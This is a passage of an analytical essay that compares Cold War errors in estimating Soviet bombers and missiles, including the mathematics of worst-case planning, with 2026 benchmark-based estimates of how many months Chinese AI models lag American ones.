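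An analyst also cannot tell from the label "mirror-imaging" which way to correct an estimate. Two years after Team B accused the estimators of mirror-imaging, Garthoff published his own list of ten fallacies in estimating intentions. According to *Estimating Intentions in an Age of Terrorism* (2005), one fallacy was that Soviet forces were larger than deterrence required, which was among Team B's main arguments. Garthoff and Team B both warned against careless assumptions about Soviet aims but drew opposite conclusions.

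The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that assessments of an adversary's intentions depend on which indicators observers use, and she finds that intelligence agencies rely heavily on evidence about the adversary's military forces. This reliance can compound errors in estimating those forces. An analyst who overestimates the number of Soviet bombers may infer that the Soviets are preparing to attack, and then use that inference to forecast still more bombers.

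American analysts had some usable warning signs, because the Bear, the medium-range missiles and the air defenses all puzzled them but mattered a great deal to the Soviets. When an adversary keeps paying for something that seems pointless, analysts have probably misunderstood what it wants. Recognizing this does not tell them the weapon's purpose, as the SA-5 shows, but it should prompt them to ask whose forces the weapon would make sense against.

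Worst-casing is easier to detect if analysts have to report their most likely figure and their margin separately. Adding up the forecasts for all the programs is another check. Team B complained that the estimators looked at each Soviet program in isolation and so missed the cumulative buildup. But looking at programs in isolation could also make forecasts too high, as CIA analysts found in 1982 when they considered what all the programs together would cost.

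The estimators had their best chance to catch the mirror-imaging in February 1960. They already knew they had forecast far too many heavy bombers, and in that month's NIEs they also corrected their low figures for medium bombers. But in the same NIEs they repeated both errors with missiles, forecasting 250 medium-range launchers and 350 to 450 ICBM launchers. If they had doubled the medium-range forecast and divided the ICBM forecast by four, as the bomber record suggested, they would have expected 500 medium-range launchers and about 90 to 110 ICBM launchers. The true figures were 709 and 91. Four years later, however, the same correction would have made the ICBM forecast much worse, because the estimate of 400 to 700 was already far too low.

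## When it is sound to plan on the worst case

A planner may reasonably prepare for more than the most likely threat. An analyst estimating the number of Soviet missiles tries to get it right, but a planner deciding how many American missiles to build also has to consider the consequences of being wrong, and having too few may be far worse than having too many.

### Balancing the two errors

Suppose that each unit by which the planner's preparations fall short costs c_u, and each unit of excess costs c_o. He considers adding one more unit. If p is the chance that the threat will exceed what he has so far, the extra unit saves c_u with probability p and wastes c_o with probability 1 − p. He should keep adding units until the two balance:

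p × c_u = (1 − p) × c_o

At that point, the chance that his preparations are sufficient is:

1 − p = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If preparing too little and preparing too much do equal harm, a planner should prepare for the median threat, which the actual threat is as likely to exceed as not. If preparing too little does nine times as much harm, he should prepare for the 90th percentile, and if it does 99 times as much, for the 99th. So if the estimators were right that a high estimate would bring only "over insurance," that was a good reason to prepare generously.

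McNamara (1967) openly argued for caution in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, saying that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case." But that rule treats every missing weapon as equally serious, and his own figures show that having fewer missiles than the Soviet Union was much less serious than being unable to retaliate. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and 400 of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, could destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. More than four-fifths of the alert weapons could therefore fail or be lost before the United States became unable to do that much damage.

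### Four cautious numbers

Analysts usually calculate a threat from several uncertain quantities. For an attack on missile silos, these include warhead accuracy, warhead reliability and silo strength. A late-1967 study of the strategic balance, which the National Security Archive has published, notes that experts' estimates of all three covered wide ranges.

Suppose that a threat is the product of four independent factors and that its median is 100. Each factor follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve, and has a 90th percentile 1.5 times its median. An analyst who uses the 90th percentile of every factor gets:

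100 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 506

But all four factors are unlikely to turn out badly together. When independent factors multiply, the spread of the result (measured in logarithms) grows with the square root of their number. The true 90th percentile is therefore:

100 × 1.5^√4 = 100 × 1.5² = 225

| Value used for each factor | Result | Chance that the true threat is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 50% |
| 74th percentile | 225 | 10% |
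| 90th percentile | 506 | 0.5% |

A planner who prepares for 506 is acting as if a shortfall were about 190 times as bad as an excess, although he may think he has chosen a ratio of 9 to 1. The mistake is hard to notice because he could defend each of his four numbers as reasonable caution.

The correction depends on the factors being independent. If the analyst has misjudged Soviet engineering in general, he may be wrong about accuracy and reliability in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the factors, the true 90th percentile is about 360, and if the factors always move together, it is 506. An analyst who wants to be cautious about several factors should first ask whether one mistake could affect them all.

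### What McNamara said about the buildup

Building too many weapons may also prompt the rival to build more. In the 1967 speech, as quoted by The New York Review of Books, McNamara said that the United States had more warheads than it had originally planned and "much more than we require." In 1961 the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but could have built many. The Kennedy administration didn't know Soviet plans, so it expanded the Minuteman and Polaris forces as a precaution. McNamara still thought the decision was justified, but he believed that Soviet planners had seen the buildup as a possible first-strike force and had built more missiles partly in response.

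In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said that designing, buying and deploying a missile force took about seven years, so he asked what the Soviets would be capable of building in that time. On that basis he chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets built less than they could have, he said, so the United States had more than it needed, and this eventually stimulated a massive Soviet buildup.

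The American margin in ICBM launchers looked excessive in 1967, but by 1970 the Soviet Union had more of them than the United States. McNamara's claim that the margin was excessive holds up better when judged by the ability to retaliate, because most American submarines would have survived a Soviet attack.

McNamara may have had other reasons for choosing 1,000. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, as saying that McNamara picked a number Congress would find "acceptably large," not one he could show to be necessary. I. F. Stone, who wrote the 1968 review, thought the buildup was a concession to the military and the arms industry. He cited Arthur Schlesinger's account that McNamara was already fighting the Air Force over the B-70 bomber and may have felt unable to cut its missile request further. McNamara could have had these motives and still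 been sincerely uncertain about the Soviets, but they make the 1,000 missiles a poor test of worst-case planning. Planners can also use a worst case to justify almost any number. The Strategic Air Command had asked for 10,000 Minutemen, and the Air Force chief of staff had cut the request to 3,000.

### Adding the rival's response

A simple addition to the earlier example shows why a response matters. Call anything the United States builds beyond the best estimate of 100 its margin, and suppose that the Soviets add r units for each unit of margin:

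new threat = original threat + r × (American preparations − 100)

Each unit the United States adds now narrows the gap by only 1 − r units. To stay 90 percent confident of having enough, it needs a margin of 125 / (1 − r) instead of 125.

That may not be worth the money. Suppose that a unit costs 1 to build and each unit of shortfall costs 10. This is the same 9-to-1 ratio as before, because a planner who falls one unit short loses 10 but has saved the 1 he did not spend. Another unit is worth building only while:

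10 × (1 − r) × p > 1

If the Soviets do not respond, the chance p that the unit will be needed must exceed 10 percent. If r is 0.5, p must exceed 20 percent, so the planner should prepare for only the 80th percentile of the original threat, plus whatever the Soviets add.

| Soviet response (r) | Preparations needed for 90% confidence | Percentile that balances the costs | Preparations at that percentile |
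|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 90th | 225 |
| 0.25 | 267 | 87th | 236 |
| 0.5 | 350 | 80th | 241 |
| 0.8 | 725 | 50th | 100 |

When r is 0.8, no margin is worth building. When r is 0.5, a planner who requires 90 percent confidence has to build 350, and the Soviets then add 125. The most likely Soviet force rises from 100 to 225, the original cautious estimate. The model leaves out delay in the Soviet response, which could make a temporary margin worthwhile, and the extra damage that the added weapons could do in a war.

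McNamara's argument against a large missile defense amounted to setting r near 1. In late 1966 he wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that such a defense would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive force. An attack would then be no less likely, and the damage would not fall "in any meaningful sense." In the San Francisco speech he called this the "action-reaction phenomenon," according to a summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). The argument is strong in the case of missile defense because a rival that wants to keep its deterrent has to add enough warheads to overwhelm the interceptors.

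The value of r is harder to estimate for offensive missiles. Stone notes that in December 1960 a Soviet Foreign Ministry official warned two Americans close to Kennedy that the Soviet Union would respond if the new administration rearmed massively. The warning fits McNamara's account, but any diplomat hoping to prevent American rearmament would have said the same. Wohlstetter doubted that such reactions explained much, and the later interviews with Soviet officials suggest that the Soviet Union would have built many missiles anyway.

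MIRVs are a better example of a hedge that may have added to the danger. The United States developed them partly as a hedge against a large Soviet missile defense. The Soviets responded with their own, which by the late 1970s were the basis of the alarm that American silos were vulnerable. The Soviets might have developed MIRVs anyway, so it is unclear how much of this danger the hedge created.

Political scientists call this general problem the security dilemma. What one country does to protect itself can make another less safe, even if neither intends to attack. Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and neither side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Missile defenses are ambiguous in this way because they could also protect a country from retaliation after it struck first. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara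 explained this danger to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused." Gwertzman (1967) reported that Kosygin saw nothing provocative in the defenses his own country was building.

### Assuming the worst about intentions

When a planner estimates the worst case for an adversary's capabilities, he can investigate limits such as factory space and the time it takes to dig a silo. He has no such limits when estimating intentions, because he can always imagine an adversary willing to take a greater risk.

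When planners cannot assign probabilities, they sometimes use a minimax rule and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. But they still have to decide which outcomes to consider. The mathematician John D. Cook gives the example of a program that calculates sines with a tiny maximum error for any angle between 0 and 2π. If a user enters a larger angle, the answer may be wildly wrong, because the programmer guaranteed the maximum error only within the chosen range.

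American officials also had to choose a range of cases to plan for. McNamara said planners should be conservative about an aggressor's intentions as well as his capabilities, but he limited them to a "plausible" case. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* similarly refers to the worst conditions that "can be reasonably postulated." How bad a case to plan for depends mostly on what counts as plausible or reasonable, and neither text gives a test for that.

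Soviet intentions affect the quantile rule through the expected loss from a shortfall. Suppose that each missing unit would do 900 times as much harm as an excess one if the Soviets attacked, and that the chance of an attack is 1 percent. The ratio of expected losses is then 9 to 1, and the planner prepares for the 90th percentile, or 225 in the example. If he treats the attack as certain, the ratio becomes 900 to 1 and he prepares for the 99.9th percentile, about 690, although he has learned nothing new about Soviet forces. A defender of worst-casing could fairly answer that weakness may itself invite an attack. The planner should then estimate how weakness changes the chance of an attack rather than assume that the chance is 100 percent.

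Assuming the worst about an adversary's intentions is most reasonable when the adversary can do little harm and protection is cheap. On the day McNamara argued against a large missile defense, he also announced a small one, costing $5 billion and directed mainly at China. He said that a Chinese attack would be insane, but that planning had to cover "even the possible irrational behavior" of adversaries (Wilson, 1967, *$5 BILLION 'THIN' PLAN APPROVED*). According to Gwertzman's sources, China might have 10 to 50 crude missiles by the mid-1970s. These could kill 5 to 10 million Americans, but a defense could reduce the deaths to fewer than a million.

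If the chance of such an attack was 1 in 100, the system would have saved 40,000 to 90,000 lives on average, at about $55,000 to $125,000 each. That would have been good value if the system worked, but the military had not yet tested either interceptor against a missile. Because China's force was small, the United States needed only a limited defense even if it assumed the worst about Chinese leaders. But Senator J. William Fulbright predicted that the thin system would "be thick before long," and McNamara himself expected pressure to expand it to defend against the Soviet Union.

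A pessimistic view of intentions can also influence the estimate of capabilities. While analysts were still unsure what the Soviet SA-5 system could do, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited it as proof of hostile intent and a reason to build an American missile defense, according to a history published by the U.S. State Department. The system turned out to be weak. The evidence about its capabilities had been ambiguous, and it was even weaker as evidence of Soviet intentions.

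### Adding the same margin twice

Suppose an analyst reports 225 without saying that it is the 90th percentile. A planner who takes it for the most likely value and multiplies by the same factor, 2.25, prepares for about 506. Both have tried to follow the 9-to-1 rule, but together they have prepared for a level that the actual threat has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding.

The planner may instead suspect that the estimate is padded and reduce it. If the analyst had reported the median of 100, dividing by 2.25 would leave only 44. An analyst who expects this may start padding his numbers to compensate, and then neither man will know what the final figure means.

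Pentagon planners sometimes added a safety margin to the intelligence estimates. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a draft from November 1965, planned against a Soviet threat worse than the NIEs had projected. If the NIEs already included a margin, as Garthoff says they sometimes did, the planners risked counting it twice. In this case they were lucky, because the missile forecasts of 1964 and 1965 were far too low.

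### When a margin is worth having

Those forecasts are the best historical argument for preparing for more than the estimate. In 1964 the agencies expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, and the true number was about 2.5 times the midpoint of that range. A planner using the distribution in the example would have prepared for 2.25 times the midpoint, or about 1,240 launchers, which is close to the true number. If he had multiplied four cautious factors together, he would have prepared for nearly 2,800, about twice the true number, so the 1964 case supports a large margin but not an unlimited one.

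The risk of surprise attack is another good reason for a margin, because a government cannot build missiles after it has been attacked. The harm from a shortfall could be far more than nine times the harm from an excess. But matching a pessimistic count of enemy missiles is often a poor way to prepare. In 1967 the United States kept most of its Polaris launchers at sea and about 40 percent of its bombers on high alert. These forces could survive a surprise attack even if the estimate of Soviet ICBMs was badly wrong, and hiding submarines did not require building more warheads.

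Some precautions against surprise attack also increase the danger of war. A government that prepares to fire as soon as it sees a warning is less likely to lose its missiles on the ground but more likely to start a war by mistake. The KGB's search for signs of an American attack cost little money, but it added to Soviet leaders' fears. The argument that too much caution does little harm does not apply to precautions like these, which may lead to war.

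Long lead times make it harder to wait for evidence. McNamara expected fielding a missile force to take seven years, while the Soviets needed only about a year and a half to build a launcher. If the United States waited until photographs showed the launchers, its response would come years late. But longer lead times also require longer forecasts, which are less reliable. The 1967 study published by the National Security Archive urged considerable skepticism about projections more than five years ahead. Greater uncertainty raises the 90th percentile of the estimate, so long lead times make a margin both more useful and more expensive.

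A planner can sometimes shorten the delay without buying the whole force. The November 1965 draft proposed spending $115 million in the next budget on two programs to develop penetration aids, devices that help warheads get past missile defenses. The United States could then deploy them "if needed" between the first signs of a Soviet defense and its completion. The same draft estimated that Poseidon, a submarine missile able to carry many warheads, would cost about $1.1 billion to develop and would first be available in August 1970, nearly five years later. McNamara thought American intelligence might not notice a Soviet MIRV program until about three years before the missiles were deployed in numbers. It was therefore sensible to start development before there was firm evidence. The decision whether to deploy the weapons could wait for better evidence of what the Soviets were building.

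### Keeping the estimate separate from the hedge

Analysts should report the most likely figure, the range around it and the evidence for both. They should calculate the range for the total rather than multiply the most cautious values of its parts. Policymakers should then decide how much worse it would be to prepare too little than too much, and how far beyond the estimate to prepare. They also need to judge separately how the rival will respond, since a response can make a sensible margin useless.

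In the 1960s, Pentagon planners used extreme scenarios to test whether the United States could deter an attack, according to a letter published by the U.S. State Department. To estimate how much damage the country could avoid in a war, they used likely scenarios and allowed for possible Soviet reactions. This was sensible because a deterrent has to work even in bad conditions, while a planner comparing defenses needs to know what each would probably achieve.

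In another draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara wrote that he expected the Soviets to have 600 to 700 ICBM launchers in fiscal 1968, instead of the 514 to 582 in the 1965 NIE. He was revising the estimate, not adding a safety margin, but he showed both sets of numbers so that anyone could see what he had changed and check it later. By October 1967 the Soviets had 720 launchers, more than either estimate, though McNamara's was closer.

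## Estimates of Chinese AI capability

American officials and researchers are now trying to estimate how far Chinese AI developers are behind American ones. They usually express this as a capability lag, the time between one developer's model reaching a level of performance and a rival's model reaching it. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to nine. Some may be wrong, but much of the spread comes from differences in what people tested and how they counted the months.

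### What outsiders can observe

The best evidence of Chinese AI capability is the models themselves. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can download and run it. The most advanced American models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. An American laboratory can therefore run a Chinese model on its own computers and give it tests that the developer has never seen, whereas Cold War analysts had no Soviet ICBM that they could test-fire.

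Chinese developers also publish technical papers. Readers can check a paper's description of the model against the downloaded parameters, but they cannot verify the developer's account of the training data and seldom learn about failed experiments.

Chips and data centers are harder to count. Outsiders can estimate legal chip sales from company accounts, but those estimates miss smuggled chips. Satellite photographs show large data centers and their power supplies, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. This ratio deserves less confidence than a test score because both totals are uncertain.

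Nobody outside a company can test a model it has not released. Either a Chinese or an American developer could be keeping a stronger model private, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the lag between released models. A secret government project would be even harder to assess, although it would need the same scarce chips.

Training methods are mostly hidden too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, explains the weaknesses of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This would matter for forecasts because a developer that depends on distillation can follow the leader closely but would struggle to overtake it, while a developer whose own methods are as good as the leader's might succeed.

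Some people try to fill these gaps by looking at China's resources. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they mistake resources for capability. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. The missile estimators of 1957 made a similar mistake when they relied on what the Soviet economy could afford.

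The evidence on researchers is less clear. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that more and more top researchers who studied in China are staying there. Both can be true, because the first figure leaves out people who never went to America. Qian's argument is mainly about the next few years. Engineers and electricity could count for much more if China learned to make enough advanced chips.

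### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* points out that OpenAI had introduced the first well-known model of this kind, o1-preview, four months earlier. Anyone who thought China was more than a year behind had to change their mind. That view had been reasonable not long before, since by Epoch AI's measure no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

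R1's reported training cost caused as much alarm as its performance. DeepSeek was said to have trained the model for $6 million, and Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. 80,000 Hours recalls that the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and many people concluded that China had caught up. The comparison was apt in a way he may not have intended, because Sputnik had led American analysts to expect far more missiles than the Soviets built. R1 proved that DeepSeek could build an excellent model, but almost two years later China's best models were still about six months behind.

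The $6 million came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model from which it developed R1. The company reported using 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which comes to $5.6 million. The paper said that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of developing the model.

Outsiders can check whether the narrower claim is plausible. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run is:

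operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

V3 has 37 billion active parameters (those it uses at each step), which anyone can confirm from the published model. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Together these figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the total in Epoch AI's database. Over the claimed 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision. A rate above the chip's limit would have shown the claim to be false. This rate is ordinary, though the calculation still relies on DeepSeek's word for the token count.

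Some American executives claimed that DeepSeek secretly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States did not allow to be sold to China. V3 did not require them, since the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported would have supplied the chip-hours for training in 57 days. But the company could have used many more chips for research and for serving customers, and outsiders cannot tell how many from a finished model. DeepSeek later acknowledged that it had also used older A100 chips in preparatory work. That falls far short of confirming the claim about H100s, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

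A model that is cheap to train is also not necessarily cheap to use. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, found that DeepSeek's models cost more and performed worse than American ones. By the following spring it had found that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work." That is surely too strong, but the paper may be right that the Chinese models of mid-2026 were much more useful than R1, the model that shocked investors.

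### The measured lags

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, its researchers measured how long ago the best American model had last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The study covered models up to December 2025 and found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months.

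In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones. This does not update the estimate of how far Chinese models lag, because it groups models by whether they are open, not by country. The two comparisons overlap because the best open models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, are closed. Epoch considered an open model to have caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of simulated re-estimates of their scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

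CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind. Its staff used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, giving equal weight to five subjects: cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, and the American GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap implies that DeepSeek's model has about a 7 percent chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

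CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared GLM-5.2, an open model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, with earlier American models. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks only. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months on these tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a cyber estimate for GLM-5.3.

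| Measurement | Comparison | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–25 | Chinese and American models | General | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open and closed models | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | General | 6 |
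| | | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Cyber | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on a simulated network |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cyber | 5 on short tasks, over 7 on a simulated network |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6–7 |

AISI's headline range leaves out its worst result. In a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than an American model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best of its time. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

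CAISI's parent department also administers American export controls on chips, so it has a stake in estimates of Chinese AI capability. Whether it would prefer a long or a short lag is unclear, since a long one would suggest that the controls are working and a short one would be an argument for tightening them. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and the British institute independently found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks.

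### Why one gap gives several numbers

Even a single model can have several lags. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5. By April the best American model, GPT-5.5 Pro, was at 159.4. Epoch AI has also found that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, which allows a gap in points to be converted into months:

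| Way of counting | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| From the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored | 8.4 |
| From the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to outscore it | 5.1 |
| The same, but measured on 28 May instead of at release | 6.3 |
| From the 7.8-point gap to GPT-5.5 Pro, at 14 points a year | 6.6 |

All four are defensible. They measure slightly different things, and none includes the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148, which is below GPT-5's score, to 159, which is just below GPT-5.5 Pro's.

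The choice of tests can matter even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's suite put it eight months behind. The two models in the following comparison are close on public tests of mathematics and science but far apart on two tests whose questions are not public. They are even further apart on a public hacking test:

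| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics (public) | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science (public) | 90% | 96% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking (public) | about 32% | 71% |
| PortBench, software (private) | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract reasoning (semi-private) | 46% | 79% |

Developers can train models to do well on public tests, and the test questions can leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But secrecy cannot explain the gap on the hacking test. A private test may also show a larger gap because it is harder or measures another skill. Several of the public tests were so easy that both models scored above 95 percent, which left little room for a gap to appear.

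A gap can look larger than it is if an outside company runs an open model badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. There is also no good evidence that Chinese developers inflate their scores more than American ones. SPAR (2026), a research program, found that developers' own scores averaged five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

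A lag in time also doesn't measure the current gap in capability, because the leaders may have made a large jump since they were at the rival's level. In June, GLM-5.2 matched the best cyber models of February, but in April two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest gains AISI had seen. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 and GLM-5.2 at 21. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found the same pattern on a general index, where GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older but was nine points below the best one available.

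The four-month gap for GLM-5.2 therefore does not justify expecting an open model to match Mythos Preview in August, four months after April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, averaged 17 steps of the simulated network attack, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes did not convert this difference into months. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months is longer than the four months for GLM-5.2, but it comes from different tests, so it is weak evidence that the gap had widened.

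Some estimates measure the gap in benchmark scores rather than in time. In early October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's finding that Chinese models were only 3 percent behind, down from 9 percent in May. The figure came from one benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. By the same scores, DeepSeek's model missed about 14 percent more points than Anthropic's. Four days later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also reported a gap of around 3 percent, which it called the lowest on record. The state newspaper was apparently repeating the same finding, so its report does not add confirmation.

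In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. This forecast does not contradict the 3 percent figure, which is a score on a test in September.

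## Worst-case reasoning about rival AI programs

American officials have to decide what to assume about the Chinese AI models they cannot test. In May 2025, Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," according to The Washington Times (2025). He thought Americans should always assume so. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned against repeating the bomber and missile gaps, when Americans overestimated Soviet forces.

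### What to assume about a hidden model

Kuiken's example was DeepSeek, whose sudden gains had surprised many Americans that winter. The Cold War has stronger examples for his argument. In 1964 American analysts forecast at most about half as many ICBMs as the Soviets had by 1970, and the Soviet biological weapons program stayed largely hidden until a scientist defected. Carlos Perez, a security director quoted in The Cipher Brief, also points to unreleased Chinese models but concludes only that the true gap may be smaller or larger than it looks.

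Since American developers also hold models back, what matters is which side waits longer:

private lag = released lag − (Chinese delay before release − American delay before release)

If released Chinese models are six months behind American ones, Chinese developers can have equally good unreleased models only if they hold them back six months longer than American developers do. A government project might do that, but most of the companies have commercial reasons not to.

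Kuiken's "at all times" is the weakest part of his advice. If a strong Chinese release shows that China is strong and a weak one shows that it is hiding something better, no release can count against the assumption. Team B reasoned similarly about Soviet submarine detection.

Shanahan's side can point to how readily Americans believe a rival is ahead. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists fears of Chinese leads in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics and AI, and compares them to the missile gap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) notes that officials sidelined the Army's and Navy's dissents on Soviet missiles, and argues that better intelligence could have delayed the American ICBM buildup. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), Shanahan describes a more basic problem of "massive uncertainty," with decision-makers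 torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

The best argument for his warning concerns China's intentions. In 2024 Kuiken's commission recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all mental work. Mateusz, who wrote a critique of AI racing at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the journalist Garrison Lovely's objection that the commission gave no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz found that the Chinese government was interested mainly in particular applications of AI, and warned that an American crash program could start the race it was meant to win. His evidence dates from early 2025, and Chinese policy may have changed since. But inferring a Chinese AGI program from a supposed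 need for one would repeat the reasoning that led American analysts to their estimate of 800 Soviet bombers.

Neither Kuiken's assumption nor Shanahan's analogy establishes what China has. Kuiken's assumption is a reasonable case to prepare for, but it is not an estimate, and he quickly began treating it as one when he said that America should be constantly racing and "pouring resources" into AI. Shanahan's analogy shows that such alarms can be false, but not that this one is, since American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs erred in both directions, going from far too high to far too low within about five years.

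### How far the missile comparison holds

Speed is the most obvious difference. A Soviet ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to build, and analysts could watch the construction. Chinese developers release new models every few months, so a wrong estimate of their released models should not last as long as the bomber gap did. Officials also have less time to act on a correct one. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counted only three published Commerce Department assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, and they came out weeks or months after the models did. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, that gap may have changed by a third by the time an assessment appears two months late.

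A model is easier to hide than a missile because it is a file. The data center that trained it is harder to hide, so analysts could estimate the chips and electricity available, much as Roland Inlow at the CIA estimated the workers that 500 missiles would require. From this they could roughly estimate the most computing a secret model could have used, though they could not detect the model itself. Developers could still build better models with the same chips as their training methods improved.

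The comparison is weakest on copying. The Soviets could copy the idea of putting MIRVs on their missiles, but they needed five more years to field them. Even a spy who stole a missile design still needed a factory, while someone who steals a model's parameters can run it on suitable chips the same day. Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI security, claimed in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. The claim is hard to check because it relied on interviews. If it is even partly right, an American developer that advances quickly also helps its rival advance.

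Unlike Soviet missile designers, Chinese companies also have products to sell. According to a second article in The Cipher Brief, Alibaba released its Qwen models openly to bring customers to its cloud business, DeepSeek did so to attract researchers, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Such companies want to look as good as possible, as Khrushchev did. But outsiders can test their open models, whereas Khrushchev's claim about ICBM production went unchecked for more than two years.

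American AI companies can benefit from warnings about China. Mateusz quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling senators in 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress." Altman may well have believed this, but he also stood to gain if others agreed. The Air Force officers who predicted hundreds of Soviet bombers believed their forecast, and they too stood to gain if others accepted it.

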